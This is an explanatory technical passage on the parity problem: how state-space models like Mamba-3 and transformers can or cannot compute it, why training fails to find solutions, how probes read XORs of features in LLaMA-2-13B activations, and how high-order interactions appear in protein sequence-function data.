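Negative multipliers are a practical problem for Mamba-2 and some similar models, which multiply long runs of multipliers by adding their logarithms, because a negative number has no real logarithm. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations instead. The model treats its state as pairs of numbers, each pair a point in the plane, and rotates each point by an angle that it computes from the input. For parity, the angle is 180° at every 1 and 0° at every 0. Rotating a point by 180° is the same as multiplying it by −1, and successive rotations combine by adding their angles.

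In their parity test, one-layer models trained on strings of at least 3 bits, with the maximum length rising from 40 to 160, and the final evaluation used 256 bits. For each design, they tried two widths and eight learning rates and kept the best. In October 2026, *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) repeated the comparison. Scaled accuracies on parity, in percent, were:

| Model | Lahoti and colleagues | *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* |
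|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mamba-3 with rotations that ignore the input | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, also scored 100 in the first of these tests with eigenvalues from −1 to 1.

The failure of the fixed rotations matches the earlier example with a = −1. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) recounts that Sarrof and colleagues had proved that models like Mamba fail because they lack negative multipliers, and that older models with negative but fixed multipliers fail because those multipliers don't depend on the input. Their theorems left open whether the same layer needs both properties, and as the title of the 2025 paper indicates, it does.

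A rotation has to be more accurate than a sign flip. A random string of 256 bits has about 128 ones, so an error of 0.7° in each half turn adds up to about 90°, and the state no longer separates odd from even. With a multiplier of −0.99 instead of −1, the state shrinks to about 28% of its size over the same string but keeps the correct sign.

Testing only at the training length can hide a model's failure on longer strings. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained several models on 16-bit strings. One Mamba run reached 99.9% accuracy at 16 bits, then fell to 88.4% at 32, 80.2% at 48 and 69.6% at 64. Ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks scored 100% at all four lengths with every random seed.

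### How little one symbol can change in a transformer

In each layer of a transformer, every position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions, an operation called attention, and then passes the result through a small feedforward network. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on how well the contents of the positions match. A transformer has the same number of layers for every input length and, unlike a recurrent model, does not carry a state along the string.

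If attention gives all n positions equal weight, it averages the bits, and flipping one bit changes the average by 1/n. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that one symbol also has little effect on the output of the whole network when n is large. If the scores that determine the weights stay between −A and A, no position can have a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1), which is 0.7% for A = 1 and 1,001 symbols. Since the other operations are smooth, changing one symbol moves the final output by at most a constant divided by n. But flipping one bit always reverses the parity, so for large n the model must give nearly the same probabilities to odd and even strings. Its cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalizes unconfident answers, therefore approaches that of guessing.

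Hahn's theorem assumes that the number of layers and the weights stay fixed as the strings get longer, and that every operation is smooth. Even then, it limits how confident a transformer can be but not how accurate, since giving the right answer a probability of 0.5001 still counts as correct. It also doesn't rule out a separate transformer for each maximum length, which could be perfect up to that length. Hahn pointed out these gaps himself and did not consider the theorem conclusive about practical systems.

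A second theorem does rule out correct answers, but only for a simplified model with "hard" attention, in which each attention head copies the one position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits to values that give them the highest scores. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however many there are, so flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the answer. The proof makes no assumption about the size of the weights or the smoothness of the network.

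### Transformers that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer with ordinary soft attention that gets parity right at every length. It finds the position whose number equals the count of ones and checks whether that position is odd or even:

- The first attention layer averages the bits, which gives every position the value k/n.
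- Position i receives the number i/n as part of its input. Its feedforward network computes ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1), divided by n. This is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, so it marks position k.
- In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. Each averages the marks, and the difference between the two averages is positive exactly when k is odd.

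In their tests it classified all strings correctly, at lengths from 1 to 1,000. Its confidence is as low as Hahn predicted. For a 999-bit string with odd parity, the paper's formula implies that the model gives "odd" a probability between 0.5 and 0.5000005. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can enlarge this difference and make the model arbitrarily confident. The theorem doesn't rule this out because layer normalization isn't smooth near zero. But real implementations add a small constant to the rescaling for numerical stability, and with this constant the cross-entropy again grows with length.

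Other constructions avoid some of the unusual features. Yang and colleagues published one in 2025 that uses a form of hard attention that can average over several positions. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) compares all of them with its own construction.

| Construction | Layers | Less realistic requirements |
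|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | every position must know the total length |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard attention; layer normalization without the stabilizing constant |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* | 3 | every position must see the whole string; no known limit on the size of the position codes |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | position codes that grow like a power of the position |

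The last construction also works when each position can attend only to earlier positions, as in most language models. Its position codes include the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, so it proves that such a transformer exists but probably doesn't describe one that training would find.

One transformer layer is not enough to compute parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this by examining the last position, where the model outputs its answer. Each attention head there computes a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits. The feedforward network and the final choice of answer then amount to a fixed number of tests of whether a polynomial in the bits is positive, negative or zero, and the degree of these polynomials does not grow with n. By Kane's bound, the model's total influence is therefore at most √n times a power of log n, while that of parity is n. OpenAI's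 sharper bound removes the logarithmic factor.

Low total influence limits accuracy on parity, as it does for threshold functions. The accuracy of any one-layer transformer on random strings therefore falls towards 50% as the strings get longer, however large its weights or precise its arithmetic.

### Why training misses these solutions

A two-layer transformer can represent parity, but Chiang and Cholak found, as others had before them, that transformers did not learn it. Hahn's bound does not explain this failure well, because it applies equally to the task of reporting whether the first symbol is a 1, which transformers learn without much trouble.

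Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that transformers whose answers depend on many bits at once are isolated in the space of weights. When the inputs are long enough, a tiny change to the weights of such a transformer tends to make it much less sensitive to its input. The loss therefore has a very narrow minimum at the solution, and gradient descent is unlikely to find it.

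For the two-layer construction without layer normalization, the output before conversion to a probability is about two millionths above zero for odd strings of 999 bits and two millionths below zero for even ones. Any change to the weights that raises all outputs by three millionths makes the model classify every string of this length as odd. The gap between odd and even outputs is much wider for short strings, which helps explain how a transformer can fit parity at the lengths it trained on and fail at longer ones.

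*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures the volume of weight settings, within a bounded range, that solve a task exactly on strings of length n. For reporting the first symbol, this volume stays roughly constant as n grows. For majority, it shrinks like 1/(n log n). For parity, it is zero once n exceeds h + 1, where h is a size parameter of the model, because each additional 1 has to reverse the output, as in the Minsky–Papert proof. This result applies to a restricted class of transformers that cannot represent parity on long strings, so it does not measure how rare the two-layer solutions are.

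Tests of length generalization show the same contrast between parity and other counting tasks. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained transformers on three families of counting tasks, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, or 256 for the hardest versions. Accuracy on one of the test sets was at least 96.8% for every majority task, and the transformers did similarly well on another family of tasks that depend on comparing counts. They did not generalize on the parity tasks, which required deciding whether a letter occurs an even number of times up to a limit.

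A current hypothesis is that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short C-RASP program can solve. C-RASP is a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts, and no such program computes parity. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) states that this criterion predicts success accurately, whereas larger models and more data do not necessarily help. It also notes that length generalization is quite sensitive to the starting weights and the learning rate, so a single failed run is weak evidence about an architecture.

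### Writing out the running parities

The difficulty for transformers comes from having to produce the answer in one pass. A model that can write down intermediate results can compute the running parity p_t of the first t bits by

p₁ = x₁, p_t = p_(t−1) XOR x_t

and for 10110 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each step depends on only two bits, the last result and the next input. One interaction of order n becomes n − 1 interactions of order 2, and the number of steps now grows with the input, as it does in a recurrent network. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering do this in words, and researchers call the method chain of thought.

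Correct intermediate results also help during training. If each one has its own label, every label depends on just two symbols, so the model no longer needs to find a faint signal in all the bits together. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that transformers can solve parity efficiently this way.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train even a one-layer transformer to solve parity with chain of thought, if the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts each next step during training. This is consistent with the one-layer limit, which applies to a single pass through the model.

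The same paper shows that a model trained on a different task, called even pairs, can solve parity with no further training. The task is to decide whether the number of places where neighbouring symbols differ is even. This number is even exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, so the answer is the XOR of those two symbols. Appending the answer to the string, removing the first symbol and running the model again brings one more bit into the XOR. For 10110, the successive answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the last is the parity.

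Long chains need very reliable steps. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the final answer is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ

because two errors cancel. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, this is only 57%. An error rate of 0.001% gives 99%.

An iterative network called SEAD avoids this build-up of errors. Its design includes a step meant to remove small numerical errors before they spread. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), SEAD trained on 16-bit strings and then computed all the running parities without error on strings of up to a million bits, but it needed L + 1 steps for a string of length L.

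### What a parity score predicts about other tasks

A model that cannot compute parity in one pass also fails on long chains of negation, because the truth of a statement with many nested negations depends on whether the number of negations is odd. Hahn notes that such a model also fails on almost every task that a machine with finite memory can solve only by counting in cycles. These results concern inputs of unlimited length, but few sentences contain more than two or three negations.

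A low parity score is weak evidence that a model will do poorly on ordinary language tasks. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same text and averaged each model's accuracy over standard language benchmarks. Mamba-2 scored 55.7%, the transformer 55.4% and Mamba-3 56.4%. Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in several ways, so the small gap between them may not be due to state tracking.

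Grazzi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, changing only the range of the multipliers, and got mixed results. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematical text better, as one might expect if these require more state tracking, but its benchmark average at 1.3 billion parameters fell from 53.1% to 52.4%. Mamba with negative multipliers predicted the same kinds of text worse, but its benchmark average at 370 million parameters rose from 47.3% to 48.2%.

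Models that pass parity can also be much worse than transformers at other tasks. On a test of finding facts in long, loosely structured documents, Lahoti and colleagues' transformer scored 58.4% and the basic version of Mamba-3 scored 23.4%. A transformer can look back at any earlier symbol, while a recurrent model has to fit everything it may need into a state of fixed size. Parity needs one bit of that state, so a parity test cannot detect this weakness.

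A model that passes parity can still fail at harder state tracking. Sign flips repeat after two steps, so they can track odd and even but can't count in threes. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, either in one matrix or in a product of several. Mamba with negative multipliers scored only 0.241 on modular arithmetic, which is consistent with this result. Mamba-3 can count in threes because it can rotate its state by 120°, and it scored 95.3% on that task in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*.

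The rotations in Mamba-3 give the same result in any order. That is fine for parity, which depends only on the number of ones, but not for tracking a series of swaps among five objects, where the order matters. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore adds reflections, whose order matters. The modified model tracked swaps better than standard Mamba-3, including in a simulated shell game.

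## Evidence from language model activations and natural data

In the tests so far, the experimenters usually chose the target and knew its interactions in advance. For a trained language model or a protein, researchers have to measure the interactions.

### Two features stored as separate directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not".

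Under the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces of the activations, features have their own directions. In the simplest version, the activations for two yes/no features a and b are

h = r + a·u + b·v

where u and v are the two directions and r is everything else. For a fixed r, the four combinations of a and b are the corners of a parallelogram. The score that a linear probe gives each corner therefore satisfies

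score(0,0) + score(1,1) = score(1,0) + score(0,1)

As with XOR of two bits, no threshold can separate the scores on the right from those on the left. The probe therefore gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, and its accuracy is at most 75% if they are equally common. If r varies from text to text but is independent of a and b, the same argument holds for each value of r, so accuracy is still at most 75%.

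As with biased bits, a linear probe's maximum accuracy is higher on unbalanced data. If a and b are independent and each occurs in 10% of texts, a probe can reach 99% accuracy on their XOR by misclassifying only the 1% of texts that contain both.

Now add one rectified unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and writes its output along a third direction.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
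|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR, and it is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can read it. The unit computes AND, which might be useful to a model for other purposes, such as detecting that the first name is Michael (a) and the last name is Jordan (b). XOR then becomes readable as a by-product. Any unit whose four outputs break the parallelogram equation also makes XOR readable, but if it breaks the equation only slightly, the probe needs a large weight, which magnifies any noise. For example, if the unit's output were 0.01 instead of 1, the weight would have to be −200 instead of −2.

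### Probing for XORs that have no use

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that when a language model makes two features linearly readable, it often makes their XOR linearly readable too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Sam Marks (2024) set out to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but ended up agreeing.

Marks used 1,500 true and false statements about where cities are, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The features were the name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement was true. The XOR of the first two features has no natural meaning. Marks trained logistic regression probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. A second dataset had random text followed by "true"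 or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case Marks checked, some probe classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly.

This is far above 75% on balanced data, so the activations don't represent these features purely additively. But the XORs accounted for less of the variation than the features themselves. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

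Linear probes do not always recover the XOR of two features. One commenter probed a different model for "Alice" XOR the sentiment of Amazon reviews and got above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75%, the additive ceiling, on the XOR. Another reported that in the small model Pythia-70m, the XOR probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

Marks worried that readable XORs would make probes unreliable. If b is absent from every training text, a and a XOR b are identical in training, so a probe for a will use both directions. When b is present, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the XOR direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. If the probe weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, two equally strong directions cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. Shah replied that basic features are probably stronger than their XORs. If the activations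 vary twice as much along the direction for a, the two contributions are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the score shrinks from 4 + 1 = 5 to 4 − 1 = 3, but every answer stays right. This fits Marks's data, where a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements.

### Computed on purpose or readable by accident

One explanation is that the model computes XORs because they help it predict text. This is plausible for XORs with "not", since negation reverses a statement's truth, but hard to believe for "true" XOR "banana". The other explanation is that the XORs are side effects of other computations in the nonlinear layers. Shah expected both to be partly true, and thought accidental XORs of three or more features would be less common.

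To test the simplest way XORs could become readable by accident, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. "Alice" and "not" were still readable in the shuffled network, but their XOR could not be read with more than 75% accuracy. So passing text through many nonlinear layers is not enough on its own to make XORs readable. Fabien Roger then ran a quick experiment that passed artificial inputs through ten random ReLU layers. XORs were unreadable when each feature appeared once in the input, but became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained models store features redundantly, so the shuffled network may understate how readable XORs become by accident.

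A commenter called Hoagy proposed a way that training could produce the XOR even if the model has no use for it. If the same attention heads help to write both features a and b, the two features compete, and the way the model writes a changes slightly when b is present. This systematic difference breaks the parallelogram equation, and its small size explains why the XORs are faint.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found something similar in a network small enough to analyse. It had 100 yes/no inputs, usually three of them on at a time, and one layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and the training target was the AND of every pair. Theorists had expected each unit to read only a few inputs. Instead, every unit read every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes, one for each combination of weights:

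| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four columns are linearly independent, so any truth table can be written as a weighted sum of them, including XOR, which was never a training target. For XOR, the weights are 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3. With one unit per class, this weight vector is about 2.4 times as long as the one that reads the first input alone. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights should therefore read the first input more easily than the XOR. When ten or more inputs were on at once, some networks learned a purely additive approximation instead.

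When inputs are sparse, this kind of sharing takes few units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a layer with m^(2/3) units, up to logarithmic factors, can make the ANDs of all pairs of m sparse features approximately readable, although there are about m²/2 pairs. The XORs are then readable too, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, and ab is the AND.

The limit on fixed features applies when the features are balanced. A thousand independent balanced features have 499,500 pairs, and a linear readout of 5,120 activations can explain, on average, at most about 1% of the variance in their XORs. No layer of that size can therefore make all these XORs linearly readable across all texts at once. Marks's probes were tested on an easier problem, because only a few features varied within each dataset. Their results do not show that LLaMA-2-13B stores a separate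 XOR for every pair of features it represents.

### Which controls help

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formally distinguishes between linearly represented features, which the activations are built from, and linearly accessible features, which a probe can recover. Marks's result is about accessibility, since probe accuracy alone can't show whether the activations are built from the XOR.

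Probing a network with random weights can show that a signal is present without training the network. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used probes to identify which of an AI agent's actions depend on earlier ones. Even when the network had random weights, the probe did clearly better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. On the trained network, it beat a surface-feature baseline by only 0.039 AUC.

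Shuffled labels also help identify probes that are too powerful. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a two-layer probe to name the colour of an object. The right answer was among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the figure was 88–99% with random labels, so the probe's accuracy was not evidence that the activations encoded colour. A nonlinear probe also can't show whether activations encode XOR, because it can compute the XOR itself from a and b.

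Neither control shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Researchers test that by intervening on the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. A test for XOR would flip the activations along the XOR direction, leave a and b unchanged, and check whether the output changes as it would if the XOR had changed. Marks did not run such a test. Until someone does, the best guess seems to be that XORs like "true" XOR "banana" are an accidental by-product of learned computation. The shuffled network rules out only the crudest version of that explanation.

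### Interactions in measured proteins

Geneticists often simulate pure interactions because these are the hardest case, but geneticists can also measure how common interactions are. In a typical experiment, they make a protein with every combination of a few mutations and measure a property of each variant, such as how tightly an antibody binds its target. With two options at each of n sites, the measurements give a real-valued function of n bits.

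Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 such datasets, covering antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. The datasets had 3 to 16 variable sites and 32 to 160,000 possible variants. Park and colleagues defined the effect of an amino acid as the average over all variants that contain it, minus the average over all variants. For sites with two options, this gives the same expansion as ±1 bits. They fitted models of increasing order, with and without a final sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions between a floor and a ceiling. The median R² on variants left out of the fit was:

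| Highest interaction order | Without sigmoid | With sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The parity of four or more sites would score zero in every row of the first column. With the sigmoid, single effects and pairs explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. Variants whose measured values differed from the pairwise prediction by more than a fifth of the measured range made up at most 2% of any dataset, and six datasets had none.

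Other groups have found similar results. In *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences*, a model with one effect per amino acid and a nonlinear output explained 78–95% of mutant effects across several datasets. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) sampled from spaces of more than 10¹⁰ sequences and called the architecture of at least some proteins "remarkably simple".

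### How the scale changes the count

Much of the fit in these results comes from the sigmoid. In one antibody dataset, CR9114-B, 99.9% of the 65,536 variants are at the lower limit of the measurement, and the sigmoid raises the first-order R² from 1% to 97%.

For example, suppose a protein works only if ten particular mutations are all present. About 0.1% of variants work, and the best linear model explains 10/1023 of the variance, or about 1%. A count of those ten mutations passed through a steep sigmoid explains nearly all of the variance. Whether the protein works is an AND of the ten mutations, which has a high interaction order as a real-valued function but can be computed by applying a threshold to their sum.

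That result could be described as a ten-way interaction or as ten separate effects with a floor. In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a critique of an early version of Park and colleagues' paper, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) prefer the first description. They argue that a new binding site may need several contacts at once, none of which is enough alone, and that a sigmoid hides this. They also note that many of the datasets measure binding free energy, which should be additive without any transformation. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) replied in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* that even free energies are measured with instruments that have a limited range.

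The sigmoid can let a model fit some real interactions that its terms leave out. On the four rows of XOR, it raises the best first-order R² from 0 to 1/3, by predicting 0 for the first row and 2/3 for the others. But in a simulation by Park and colleagues with four sites, ten options per site and only three-way effects, the first- and second-order models explained nothing, as they should. So the sigmoid is unlikely to have produced all of the simplicity, though how much it contributed probably varies between datasets.

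### How the reference sequence changes the count

Many geneticists measure each mutation against one natural sequence, the wild type, instead of against the average of all variants. This corresponds to writing bits as 0 and 1, with the wild type as all zeros. The two codings describe the same data but divide it up differently:

| Function | Constant, site 1, site 2 and pair, relative to wild type | The same terms, relative to the average | Variance explained by average single effects |
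|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2/3 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, −2 | ½, 0, 0, −½ | 0 |

Dupic and colleagues use the AND example to argue that the choice of reference is a matter of interpretation. AND is a pure interaction relative to the wild type but mostly additive relative to the average. The pattern reverses for XOR, where each mutation has a large effect on the wild type but no effect on average.

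Dupic and colleagues also showed that least squares gives the same predictions in either coding at every order, at least with two options per site. They therefore agree with Park and colleagues that high-order terms add little to the variance explained in many of these datasets, but they still call those terms "widespread and significant". When they analyzed another CR9114 dataset, a fifth-order model predicted held-out variants best, and some fifth-order terms reached 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005.

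Both statements can be true because a term can be large when measured relative to the wild type and still explain little variance at its own order. For example, a three-site mask is 1 in only an eighth of variants, and its variance is 3/7 additive, 3/7 pairwise and 1/7 three-way. Park and colleagues also object that measurement noise inflates wild-type terms. In their simulation of a full fifth-order model, the estimated fifth-order terms were much larger than all the others, although the true fifth-order terms were zero.

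The share of variance is the natural measure of how well a model predicts a randomly chosen variant, and it supports Park and colleagues. It is less useful for working out which mutations a particular ancestor could have acquired one at a time, because a few variants that fail unexpectedly can block a path.

### Evidence for more high-order structure

Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations that separate two fluorescent proteins. They found many high-order interactions, but these were a very small fraction of the possible ones. *Minimum epistasis interpolation for sequence-function relationships* cites "abundant evidence" that pairwise terms are not enough to capture the measured data.

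Interactions among three or more sites can explain more of the variance in larger sequence spaces. In one domain of the human protein GRB2, with 34 mutated sites, they explain about 15% of the variance in abundance across held-out variants, even when the model includes a sigmoid. That is nearly two thirds of the variance due to interactions of any order.

The order of an interaction also depends on what the experimenter treats as a variable. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* found that pairs of amino acids account for most of the protein's preference for one DNA sequence over another. If the DNA bases are also treated as variables, these pairs become interactions of order three or four. Similarly, x₁x₂x₃ looks like a pairwise interaction in any experiment that holds x₃ fixed.

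### Variants outside the sample

When the test variants are a random sample from a complete set of combinations and pairwise terms explain 96% of the variance (R² = 0.96), parity-like terms on the varied sites can account for at most 4%. This limit does not apply to sites that the experiment held fixed, or to variants much further from the wild type than those in the sample.

Low-order models seem to extrapolate better for some proteins than for others. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) compared MULTI-evolve, a machine-learning method for designing proteins, with a simple additive model on variants of the enzyme APEX with five to nine mutations. MULTI-evolve did no better than the additive model on held-out test data and did not capture the interactions in its training data. For the shell protein of the virus AAV2, pairwise terms account for most of the interaction variance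 close to the training data, but interactions of order three to eight account for almost all of it among variants that are, on average, more than ten mutations away.

Even a perfect fit to variants with few mutations cannot rule out parity among variants with more. If the true function were the parity of 100 sites, each variant with one mutation would differ from the wild type by 1, and an additive model would fit all of these variants perfectly. A pairwise model would fit the single and double mutants perfectly, but it would predict −3 for every triple mutant, where the true value is 1.
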